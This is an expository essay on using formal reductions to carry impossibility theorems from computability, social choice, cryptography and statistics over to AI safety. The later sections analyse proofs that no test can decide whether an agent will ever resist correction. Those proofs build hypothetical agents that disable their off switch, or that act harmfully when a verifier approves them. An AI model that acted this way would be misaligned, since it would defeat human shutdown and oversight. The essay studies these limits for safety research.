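# Using formal reductions to carry impossibility theorems over to AI safety problems

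## What a reduction proves and what an impossibility theorem rules out

An impossibility theorem proves that no method can do a certain job under certain conditions. AI safety researchers have borrowed such theorems from logic, computer science and economics. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy listed more than forty results they judged important for AI and marked several as unproved.

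A researcher usually starts from an already proved theorem (the source theorem) and states the safety question formally (the target problem). The researcher then gives a reduction, which shows that anyone who solved the target problem could also do what the source theorem rules out. It follows that nobody can solve the target problem. The whole argument, from the source theorem to a conclusion about AI, is called a transfer. A transfer also needs premises about what real agents, data or people are like. The proof does not establish these modelling assumptions, and they are usually the part most open to dispute.

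### Reductions and their direction

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each member of a collection, usually an infinite one. Examples are whether a number is prime and whether a program ever stops. Each member is an instance, and mathematicians identify the problem with the set of instances whose answer is yes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, a set is decidable if some machine halts on every input with the right answer. A method that fails on even one instance therefore does not decide the problem.

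A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable function f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B, such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. Anyone with a solver for B can then solve A by translating the instance, running the solver and returning its answer. Bun's lecture slides *More on Reductions* (2024) use a wider definition that also covers algorithms for A that call the solver for B as a subroutine any number of times.

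Bun separates two uses of a reduction from A to B. If B is decidable, then so is A, and if A is undecidable, then so is B. An impossibility proof needs the second use, so A, the problem being translated, must be the one already known to be impossible.

Reducing a problem to the halting problem does not show that the problem is hard. For example, checking whether a number n is even is easy, but it can be reduced to the halting problem by translating n into a program that stops if n is even and loops forever if n is odd. The program then stops exactly when n is even. Papers sometimes word the direction of a reduction loosely. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an undecidability proof as going "by reduction to the halting problem", where the usual convention would be "from". A reader can check a transfer by looking at which problem's instances go into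 the map, rather than relying on the preposition.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, given a program P and an input x, whether P ever stops when run on x. Even a single case can be very hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. For over three centuries no mathematician could determine whether such a program would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that it never does.

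Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts on a given input. To prove this, suppose there is a program H such that H(P, x) returns true if P halts on x and false otherwise. We can then use H to write a program D that takes the code of a program P and computes H(P, P) to determine whether P halts when given its own code. If the result is true, D loops forever, and if it is false, D halts. Now suppose D runs on its own code. If D halts, then H(D, D) is true, so D loops forever. If D does not halt, then H(D, D) is false, so D halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

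Given that the halting problem is undecidable, reductions can prove that other problems are too. The University of Washington lecture slides *Undecidability and Reductions* give a toy example, the problem of deciding whether a program Q, on input x, ever prints HELLO WORLD. The reduction takes any program P and input x, and builds Q by deleting every output statement from P and inserting a command that prints HELLO WORLD immediately before each point where P could stop. If P halts on x, Q prints HELLO WORLD. If P runs forever, Q prints nothing, because it never reaches the inserted commands. A checker that could decide this for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

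The deletion step is necessary because P might otherwise print the words itself and then run forever. The translation must also always finish, which it does because it only edits the text of P without running it.

A small change to a question can change whether it is decidable. We can decide whether a program prints ERROR within its first 100 steps by running it for 100 steps. But it is undecidable whether the program prints ERROR at some point after step 100, and the same construction proves this if we add 100 idle steps at the start.

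Henry Gordon Rice generalised the toy case in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof uses the same trick as above. Suppose a checker exists for some property, and suppose that a program which never halts lacks that property (otherwise, we use the opposite property). Let b be any program that has the property. Given a program a and an input i, we can write a new program that runs a on i and then behaves exactly like b. The new program has the property if a halts on i and lacks it otherwise, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

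Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour, so a question about its text, such as whether it contains an if-statement, can be decidable. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about all programs, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know" or that rejects some good programs along with all the bad ones. According to Bun, engineers in practice use heuristics that are right on most real programs, restrict programmers to a weaker language in which halting is decidable, or have the programmer supply hints that a tool can turn into a proof. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with a fixed finite memory must eventually halt or repeat an earlier state, so its halting is decidable in principle. However, a machine with a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check in practice.

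Four kinds of impossibility matter for AI safety: undecidability, hardness that depends on an unproved assumption, sets of axioms that contradict one another, and limits on what a sample of data can reveal. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the field into five mechanisms that match these fairly well. Undecidability falls under their "deduction", hardness under "intractability", and contradictory axioms under "tradeoffs". They split the limits of data into "induction", where a finite sample fits many hypotheses, and "indistinguishability", where even an infinite sample would not help.

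### Hardness that depends on an assumption

Many problems can be solved in principle but, as far as anyone knows, not in a reasonable time. Complexity theorists can rarely prove this outright. The best-known unproven case is the conjecture that P, the class of problems solvable in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input, is smaller than NP, the class whose yes-answers have short, checkable proofs. Theorists therefore prove conditional impossibilities of the form "if problem A is hard, then so is problem B". The standard example in machine learning comes from cryptography.

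It uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random examples, each labeled by an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh examples from the same source. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, distinguishes two kinds of hardness result. Some assume only a conjecture like P ≠ NP but apply only to learners that must write their hypothesis in a particular form. Others apply whatever form the hypothesis takes but need stronger, cryptographic assumptions.

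A learning problem can be hard solely because the learner's answer must take a particular form. For example, learning formulas that consist of two AND-clauses joined by an OR is NP-hard if the learner must answer with a formula of the same shape. Pitt and Valiant found in 1988 that it can be done in polynomial time if the learner may answer in another shape.

Kearns and Valiant's 1994 paper *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* removed the restriction by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In the RSA cryptosystem, Alice picks two large primes, publishes their product N and an exponent e, and keeps a decryption exponent d secret. Bob encrypts a message x by computing y = x^e mod N, and Alice recovers x by computing y^d mod N. Eve, the eavesdropper, also knows N and e, so she can encrypt messages of her own and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and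 message as she has time for. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from examples, she could decrypt Bob's messages.

Kearns and Valiant took the last bit of the message x as the label. The input consists of N, e, the ciphertext y, and its successive squares y², y⁴ and so on, all modulo N. A learner trained on examples that Eve made herself returns a hypothesis that predicts the last bit of a new message. The hypothesis need not predict well, because an earlier theorem by Alexi and colleagues (1988) shows how to turn any advantage over coin-flipping of at least one over some polynomial into full decryption. Including the successive squares keeps the function simple, since decryption then only requires multiplying the right ones together, which a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do. So unless RSA is breakable, no efficient algorithm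 learns Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata and for constant-depth threshold circuits, which they regarded as simplified neural networks.

In each of these cases, a short formula fits the data (Alice has it), but the learner cannot find it in time. This conclusion depends on the assumption that factoring integers is hard. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors them in polynomial time, so the argument applies only to ordinary computers.

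Kearns and Valiant's hardness result is also a worst-case result, because they chose a distribution of examples that makes learning hard. Learning might be easier on other distributions. But *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proved, under a different cryptographic assumption, that automata remain hard to learn even when the examples are uniformly random. For other classes, the distribution makes a large difference. Servedio reports that for ORs of polynomially many AND-clauses over n variables, a known algorithm needs about n^(log n) steps on uniform examples at fixed accuracy, while the best known algorithm for arbitrary distributions needs roughly 2^(n^(1/3)).

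### Axioms that cannot all hold

Some impossibility theorems list conditions that each look reasonable and prove that nothing can meet them all, regardless of computing power. The examples most often borrowed for AI come from voting theory. Stanford University's textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes a social welfare function, which turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group, from a social choice function, which turns them into a single winner.

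Kenneth Arrow's theorem is about social welfare functions, which combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose there are three or more alternatives, and the function accepts every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimity, and orders each pair of alternatives using only how voters order that pair. Then it must copy the ranking of one voter, called a dictator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that choose a single winner. If at least three alternatives can win and the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, then the rule always elects the same voter's favourite.

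One can derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem by building a group ranking out of the voting rule. Suppose a strategy-proof rule exists and, for simplicity, that every alternative can win. To decide whether the group ranks a above b, move a and b to the top of every ballot without changing which of the two is higher, then run the election. The winner ranks higher in the group ranking. This is a reduction because it translates each question about the group ranking into an election that the voting rule can decide.

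We still have to check that the ranking meets Arrow's conditions, and nearly all of this follows from one observation. If a single voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from a to c, then the old ballot ranked a above c and the new one ranks c above a. Otherwise, the voter would gain by lying in one of the two situations.

- If all voters put some set of alternatives above everything else, the winner comes from that set. To see this, start from any election that a member of the set wins and switch to the new ballots one voter at a time. The winner cannot leave the set, because no new ballot places an outsider above a member. So the election between a and b always elects a or b, and if everyone prefers a, then a wins.
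- The result depends only on how voters order a and b. Changing the rest of the ballots one at a time cannot move the win from a to b, since that would require some voter to reverse the two.
- The ranking has no cycles. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Move all three to the top of every ballot and hold the election. Say a wins (the other cases are alike). Now slide b down to third place on each ballot in turn. This never lifts b or c above a, so a keeps winning. But with a and c in the top two places everywhere, c should win. That is a contradiction.

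Arrow's theorem implies that the ranking has a dictator, and the original rule always elects the dictator's favourite. Suppose instead that it elected a when the dictator's favourite was b. Moving a and b to the top of each ballot would then have to change the winner to b, because the dictator prefers b. The same one-ballot-at-a-time argument rules out that change, because no voter has reversed a and b.

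More computing power does not help against a theorem like this. Avoiding its conclusion requires giving up one of its conditions, for instance by assuming that voters' rankings follow some pattern. That assumption helps in practice only if real voters' rankings follow the pattern.

### Limits on what a sample can reveal

The last kind of impossibility comes from statistics. Suppose that a sound machine never fails and that a faulty one fails at random on one output in 10,000, with its other outputs distributed exactly like the sound machine's. An inspector sees 1,000 independent outputs from one of the two. The faulty machine has a 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5%, chance of producing no failures in the sample, and a sample without failures is distributed exactly like one from the sound machine. So any test that passes the sound machine 95% of the time must pass the faulty one at least 0.905 ×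 95%, or about 86%, of the time. The inspector would need about 30,000 outputs to reduce the faulty machine's chance of producing no failures to 5%.

This limit carries over to other tasks by reduction. Anyone who could estimate a machine's failure rate to within less than 1 in 20,000 could tell the two machines apart by checking whether the estimate is above or below that figure. Estimating the rate that precisely therefore needs at least as much data as telling the machines apart. Statisticians call this the two-point method. If the two machines' outputs had the same distribution, no amount of data would distinguish them. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this case indistinguishability.

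None of this depends on an unproved conjecture, but it does assume that the inspector can see the machine's outputs and not its internals. Servedio gives an example of how much access can matter. A parity function is 1 when an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Michael Kearns proved, without any complexity assumption, that no efficient algorithm learns parity functions from statistical queries, which return approximate averages over the data. An algorithm that sees individual examples with correct labels can learn parity functions efficiently.

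### Four terms from AI safety

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or provoking them. Soares and colleagues (2015) set out five criteria, which run as follows in Nayebi's paraphrase:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
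4. Any sub-agents or successors that it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. In the absence of shutdown, it pursues its intended goal like any ordinary goal-directed agent.

Without the fifth criterion, a machine that never did anything would qualify.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a capable model to report honestly what it believes, including what its trainers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center posed it in 2021 with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the owners watch through a camera. If a thief swaps the diamond for a picture of it, the camera shows nothing wrong, though the system's internal predictions may well reflect the theft. The owners want an answer based on those predictions, but training the system on their own judgements may instead teach it to report what they would conclude from the camera.

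Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that gives each output a score, usually modelling the probability that someone prefers output y to output z as 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Nayebi objects that using a single score merges every norm into one quantity, with no guarantee that obeying a shutdown command outweighs doing the task well. The people who supply the comparisons may also disagree, which makes the theory of voting relevant.

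Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately alters its input. For a classifier, the usual definition fixes a distance ε and requires every input within ε of x to receive the same label as x. In the familiar failure, someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier switches to a wrong label. Researchers measure the robust error, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input has some point within ε that the classifier gets wrong. It is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the unaltered input is itself within ε.

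## How to carry an impossibility theorem over to a safety problem

Carrying an impossibility theorem over to an AI safety problem takes six steps. The researcher states the target problem, chooses a source theorem, maps one onto the other, inspects the instances that the map produces, tests each assumption, and words the conclusion. A correct proof cannot make up for a misstated problem or a misworded conclusion.

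### Step 1: State the target

The claim "Nobody can verify that an AI system is safe" is too vague for any theorem to apply to it. The researcher has to define "safe" and specify which systems the claim covers, what the verifier can inspect (only outputs, or also code and internal activity), how much time and memory the verifier has, and whether it must always be right or only very probably right.

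Some definitions are too easy to meet. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives the example of calling an encryption scheme secure if nobody can work out its secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted meets this definition. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), a theorist recalls an operating-system designer who had a formula for "no leaks". The formula was a theorem of set theory, true of every function, so proving it for his system would have shown nothing about the system.

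An impossibility proof tells us little about AI if it defines safety in a way that no system could satisfy. Suppose a safe agent must obey every order from each of two operators. No such agent exists, because the operators can give opposite orders, so the impossibility comes from a flaw in the definition. Trying the definition on a few simple systems that are obviously safe or unsafe can help catch this mistake.

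Even a sensible definition may describe a simplified system. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) discusses Bluetooth pairing, in which two devices agree on a key and their owner compares two six-digit numbers to rule out an intruder. A 2009 security proof by Yehuda Lindell treated each device's public key as an indivisible object. In real devices the public key is a point with two coordinates, and the six-digit number depended only on the first. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder could replace the second coordinate in transit. There was then a 25% chance that both devices would settle on a key the intruder knew.

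### Step 2: Choose the source theorem

The best guide to a source theorem is whatever makes the target hard.

| What makes the target hard | Field | A result to start from |
|---|---|---|
| One test must be right about every program | Computability | Rice's theorem |
| A rule must merge conflicting rankings | Social choice | Arrow's theorem |
| Someone hides a fact from an observer with limited computing time | Cryptography | Hardness of learning, assuming RSA is secure |
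| Several hypotheses fit the same data | Learning theory | The two-point method |
| Many parties must reach agreement by exchanging messages | Communication complexity, which counts the bits they must exchange | The bound on comparing two files (see step 5) |

A theorem is a poor choice if the safety problem lacks a feature that the theorem's proof depends on. For example, a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size always stops, and a checker could in principle run it on every possible input. The undecidability of the halting problem therefore doesn't show that checking such a network is impossible. The obstacle is the number of inputs, so a theorem about running time would be a better choice.

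Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey is a catalogue of possible sources for a reduction. It sorts results by the five mechanisms and by domain, which is either symbolic, for formal models, or data, for systems that learn from observation. Its main table has 46 rows for 44 named results, since two results appear twice with different references. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark 33 rows as proved, five as proved without full rigour, and eight as unproved. The unproved results include Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it, and the impossibility of interrupting an intelligent agent, which the table lists as holding only under limited assumptions. The three results that the survey itself introduces have proof sketches and are marked as proved without full rigour.

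A theorem marked "proved" is proved only in its own setting, which may be far from real AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limited their application. One of the less rigorous entries is Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot control AI, which the table describes as proved "under degenerate conditions". The survey points out that the same proof would show that people cannot control one another, or even themselves. The proof therefore probably relies on a stricter notion of control than anyone needs.

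### Step 3: Build the map and check its direction and cost

Unlike a reduction, an instantiation needs no translation between problems, because the target problem already falls within the source theorem's setting. For example, suppose that seven departments of a company each rank three AI systems, and a fixed rule uses the rankings to decide which system to buy. This is an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly. Unless the rule always selects one particular department's favourite, some department can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking. The researcher only has to check the theorem's conditions, which are that any of the three systems could win and that the departments might hold any rankings.

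An analogy, unlike a reduction, does not map one problem to the other or show that the theorem's conditions hold. For example, Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of a certain strength cannot prove its own consistency. This sounds like the claim that no AI can fully understand itself, and the similarity may suggest where to look for a reduction. But to prove the claim that way, one would have to define "understand" and show how a self-understanding AI would produce the proof that Gödel ruled out.

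A reduction in the wrong direction also proves nothing about hardness. To prove that it is hard to check whether an AI system ever takes a forbidden action, a researcher must start from an arbitrary program and build an AI system that takes a forbidden action exactly when the program stops. Suppose the researcher instead starts from the AI system and writes a program that simulates it and stops at the first forbidden action. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, could then do the check by determining whether this program stops. This shows that an oracle would be enough for the check, but not that the check requires one, so the fact that no such oracle exists doesn't prove the check is impossible. The same reduction works for a traffic light with four states, which anyone can check by watching one cycle.

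A reduction in the right direction may still add too much computation to give a useful bound. Suppose a researcher proves that anyone who can detect a certain hidden behaviour in a model can also break a cipher. The proof turns a detector that takes T steps into an attack that takes n^6 × T steps, where n is the length of the key. Since n^6 is a polynomial, a polynomial-time detector would give a polynomial-time attack, which complexity theorists would count as fast. Now let n be 1,024 and suppose that the best possible attack takes 2^80 steps. Then n^6 is 2^60, and the theorem implies only that a detector needs at least 2^80 / 2^60 = 2^20 steps, or about a million. A laptop can do that in a fraction of a second, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector at this key length.

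Cryptographers call this loss the tightness gap. In Koblitz and Menezes's general definition, a reduction takes an adversary that succeeds with probability ε in time T and produces a solver for the hard problem that succeeds with probability ε′ in time T′. The gap is (T′ε)/(Tε′), and the reduction is tight if the gap is small.

### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes have argued since 2004 that cryptographers oversell their security proofs, partly by neglecting this gap. One of their examples is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces pseudorandom bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo n. An asymptotic theorem lets a user extract on the order of log log n bits from each squaring, and some people read this as permitting 9 bits for a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put these numbers into one of the best concrete versions of the theorem and found that the theorem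 guaranteed security only against an adversary with a negative running time. For a well-known reduction in lattice-based cryptography, they and their colleagues calculated a gap of 2^504 at reasonable parameter values.

A large gap does not mean that a system is weak, because someone may later find a tighter proof, but sometimes the system is weaker than its designers thought. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS chose one set of parameters so that forging a signature would take about 2^128 operations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha found an attack that needed 2^95. The attack did not contradict the designers' reduction, which was asymptotic.

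A reduction may also require information that nobody knows a practical way to find. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved the message authentication scheme NMAC secure with a reduction that used a pair of messages of this kind, which exists but which no known practical method can find. His premise therefore had to hold even against attackers who are given such information, but he had considered only ordinary attacks when judging it. Koblitz and Menezes redid the analysis for a version of NMAC that used the hash function MD5, and the guarantee fell from 2^44 queries to at most 2^22.

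The Journal of Cryptology published *Another look at "provable security"* (2007) as a "position paper". The accompanying *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some researchers thought the paper unsuitable for the journal. Goldreich called the paper's claims "utterly wrong". He argued that designers' intuition is a poor substitute for proof because attackers behave in ways that designers do not expect. In his examples of "secure" schemes that people later broke, the proofs were sound but the definitions of security were inadequate. A blog post, *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, objected that lacking a proof hardly makes a statement more likely to be correct.

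Koblitz and Menezes answer that they oppose the hype around proofs, not the proofs themselves. Their case is partly about bad definitions, but they also list 35 protocols or types of protocol whose security proofs were flawed.

Both sides agree that researchers should pay attention to how much a reduction loses, and Goldreich warns against treating "polynomial time" as all that matters. A loose reduction gives a cryptographer less assurance that a system is secure, but it can be good news in AI safety because it leaves less reason to think that a detector is impossible.

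### Step 4: Look at the instances

A reduction from the halting problem typically produces an AI system that runs an arbitrary program to the end and then misbehaves. Nobody would build such a system for ordinary use, and a regulator could refuse to approve it. A checker might therefore still be right about every system on the market.

A contrived instance may still matter. Goldreich argues that what is contrived in one setting may be natural in another, and he accuses Koblitz and Menezes of dismissing contrived counterexamples in cryptography altogether. Cryptographers once thought it far-fetched to worry about an attacker who could have any chosen ciphertext decrypted, but such attacks later harmed real systems.

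How much strange instances matter depends on who chooses the instance. If an adversary chooses it, strange instances cannot be discounted. Developers who want to pass the check can keep to designs that are easy to check. Training is an intermediate case because it does not normally select for systems that defeat the checker, but it may start to if the checker's verdict is part of the training objective.

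### Step 5: Drop each assumption in turn

The researcher should next remove the assumptions one at a time and look for a possibility result. Suppose two developers each hold an n-bit file, such as a copy of a model's weights, and want to know whether the files are identical. Any fixed procedure that is always right must sometimes exchange at least n bits. If it always exchanged fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than the 2^n possible files. Some two different files, x and y, would then produce the same conversation, whether both developers held x or both held y. That conversation would also take place if one developer held x and the other y, because each would see the same messages as when the files matched. They would wrongly conclude that the files are identical.

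If the developers don't need certainty, they can compare their files with a much shorter message. One developer reads their n-bit file as a number, picks a prime p at random from the first n² primes, and sends p along with the remainder when the number is divided by p. The other developer computes the remainder for their own file and compares. Different files give the same remainder only if p divides the difference between the two numbers. This difference is less than 2^n, so it has fewer than n distinct prime factors, and the chance of picking one of them is less than n/n² = 1/n. For files of a trillion bits, the message takes fewer than 200 bits and the chance of error is below one in a trillion.

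The impossibility result depended on requiring certainty, and few developers would require it. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly hold that, across the field, limits on deduction rule out perfect guarantees of safety but probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

Other assumptions may be harder to give up. A possibility result helps only if its changed assumption is true of real systems, and failing to find such a result does not prove that none exists. The most worrying assumptions are those the proof uses but the paper never mentions, since readers will not think to question them.

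### Step 6: State the conclusion with its quantifiers

Rice's theorem implies that for every checker of program behaviour, there is some program on which the checker gives a wrong answer or none. But no single program defeats every checker, because for any given program, either the checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right. Neither is useful, but they show why an undecidability theorem alone cannot prove that a particular model is impossible to verify.

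A careful conclusion might read, "No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program ever takes a forbidden action." Without "for every program", readers may take it as a claim about the particular system they are considering. The conclusion should also specify which methods the theorem covers. Security proofs in cryptography have a similar limit, because they cover only the attacks that their model allows. Koblitz and Menezes quote the cryptographer Victor Shoup, who wrote that a security proof leaves an attacker no option but "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem", and reply that history has repeatedly proved him wrong.

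When an impossibility theorem rests on an unproven assumption, the safety conclusion needs to state that assumption, because it may turn out to be false. For example, many lower bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and used the proof checker Lean to verify the refutation. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm searches through every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. A refutation leaves those lower bounds without a proof, but the new algorithm does not make the problems easier in practice.

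### What a proof checker secures

Lean is a program that checks whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's last theorem as an example. This version states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any supposed proof of it.

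An impossibility theorem can have a worse error, a formal statement that is faulty but still true. If the formal definition of a safe agent contradicts itself, as in the example of the two operators, Lean will accept a proof that no safe agent exists.

The formal statement may also be narrower than the claim in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, but the main result in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Szeider found that the Lean statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem.

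Reading the statement can take a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. For a theorem about AI safety, a person would have to read the definitions of terms like "agent", "preference" and "shutdown" and judge whether they describe real systems, because Lean cannot check this.

Lean can help with step 5, however. A researcher can delete an assumption and rerun the checker. If the proof still passes, it doesn't depend on that assumption. If it fails, the assumption may be necessary, or a different proof may work without it.

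Cryptographers have found that formal analysis can miss an attack when its model leaves something out. Researchers had analysed one option of TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures web traffic, both by hand and with automated tools. Koblitz and Menezes describe how, in 2019, Drucker and Gueron discovered an attack on that option that deceives a client about who it is communicating with. Drucker and Gueron warned that automatically produced proofs may be wrong or incomplete if the model does not capture all the assumptions.

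## Deciding in advance whether an agent will ever resist correction

Before switching an agent on, an operator would like to know whether it will ever resist correction. Nayebi proved in 2025 that no test can answer this correctly for every agent in every environment. The proof is a reduction of a few lines from the halting problem, which is undecidable.

### From halting to misbehaviour

Nayebi's target problem is EVERBAD, the set of all agent-environment pairs in which the agent has a nonzero probability of ever violating corrigibility, for instance by disabling its off switch. The map takes an arbitrary program P and pairs a dummy environment with an agent that runs P, does nothing else in the meantime, and disables its off switch if P halts. This pair belongs to EVERBAD exactly when P halts, so a test for EVERBAD would solve the halting problem.

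Nayebi's definition of corrigibility also requires the agent to pursue its task, so an agent that idles forever might violate it even if P never halts. The reduction works if the agent can do nothing better than idle in the dummy environment. Nayebi defines corrigibility for a game with a fixed number of rounds, but the proof requires a game with no limit on rounds.

The agents in this reduction are contrived, but Nayebi is concerned with attackers, who might overwrite an agent's safe values with any program, even if developers built those values in and made every successor inherit them. An operator can respond to such an attack without deciding EVERBAD, by comparing the running code with a saved copy of the approved agent and shutting down anything that differs. The theorem allows this check, which would also stop some harmless agents.

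In a summary post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi describes the proposition and its extension to stronger overseers as simple reductions that "might be folklore".

### Overseers with oracles

The extension gives the overseer an oracle that can answer any one kind of question, such as whether a program halts. Nayebi has in mind "scalable oversight" protocols, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. In debate, for example, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. Nayebi treats the set of valid transcripts of such a protocol as an oracle. By a classic theorem, which he credits to Emil Post, no machine with a given oracle can decide which machines with the same oracle halt. When P has an oracle, the reduction above therefore shows that an overseer with that oracle cannot decide which agents with the same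 oracle will ever misbehave.

The result depends on the agent having the same oracle as the overseer. An overseer with a halting oracle could decide EVERBAD for ordinary agents by asking whether a program that searches all their possible runs for a violation ever halts. So the corollary does not show that a stronger overseer cannot check a weaker agent. Nayebi finds that an ordinary algorithm can check the transcripts for debate in its original form. In that case the oracle adds no power, and the corollary reduces to the original proposition.

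Nayebi also places the problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks sets by how hard it is to confirm that something belongs to them. A set is in Σ₁ if a search can confirm each of its members in finite time. The set of halting programs is in Σ₁ because one can run a program until it stops. A set is in Π₁ if a search can confirm each non-member in finite time. The higher levels Σₖ₊₁ and Πₖ₊₁ are defined the same way, except that the search may consult an oracle for a set in Σₖ.

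Nayebi places EVERBAD with an oracle from Σₖ in Πₖ₊₁, but the correct level is Σₖ₊₁. One can confirm a violation by simulating the agent under every possible sequence of coin flips, for longer and longer times, until a violation appears. The formula in his proof expresses that no violation ever occurs, so it defines the pairs outside EVERBAD. Without an oracle (k = 0), placing EVERBAD in Π₁ would also contradict his main result that it is undecidable. Since EVERBAD is in Σ₁, one could then decide it by searching for a violation and for proof that none occurs, side by side, until one search succeeded. The February 2026 workshop version also gives the level as Πₖ₊₁.

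EVERBAD is undecidable either way, but its level determines what an overseer can establish. Running an agent can reveal that it is unsafe, but can't confirm that it will always be safe. No procedure can list exactly the safe agents either, so any formal proof system that proves only true statements must fail to prove that some safe agents are safe. Otherwise, searching through all its proofs would produce such a list.

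### A harmless program that a trusted verifier cannot pass

For any verifier, one can write a harmless program that the verifier cannot approve. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider systems that either answer a question or abstain. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem instance that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three.

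The basic proof takes a verifier A that always finishes, and a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G always halts, G loops forever. Otherwise, G halts. A safe verifier can never output that G always halts, because that would be false. G therefore always halts, and anyone who trusts A can prove it by this argument. The full proof also covers verifiers that are randomised or sometimes run forever. There, G receives a supposed record of one of A's runs and only has to check it.

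The same construction works for harm. Suppose G runs A on G's own code, enters a harmful state if A classifies G as harmless, and stops otherwise. If A never classifies a harmful agent as harmless, then G is harmless but A cannot certify it. Because G runs A, the argument also requires that A always finish and never enter a harmful state itself.

People can pass G when A cannot because they trust A. Their proof assumes that A is safe, and if it isn't, G may loop forever and they may be wrong. If A made the same assumption, it would reach the same conclusion and announce it, and the announcement would make the conclusion false. A second verifier that trusts A can pass G, but as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, there will be another program that the second verifier cannot pass.

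"Safe" is a misleading word for this property, because a system that disables its off switch without making any claims would qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan later retitled the paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* and replaced "safe" with "accurate" throughout. They also proved a version that tolerates some error. Suppose a verifier always finishes, and for any program on which it ever answers "halts", the frequency of that answer is within 0.25 of the program's true chance of halting. Then there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the verifier always abstains.

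### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi proposes to avoid undecidability by asking only whether the agent violates corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, H, where H is at most polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's code. He states that the agent-environment pairs whose probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero form a set in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time with only a small chance of error on each instance.

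The algorithm simulates the agent many times for H steps, calculates the fraction of runs that contain a violation, and adds random noise for privacy. It outputs "SAFE" if the result is below 1/4. But the proof guarantees only that the result is probably within 1/2 of the true probability, so even a perfectly safe agent might score 0.4 and fail. More runs would fix this by making the estimate more accurate.

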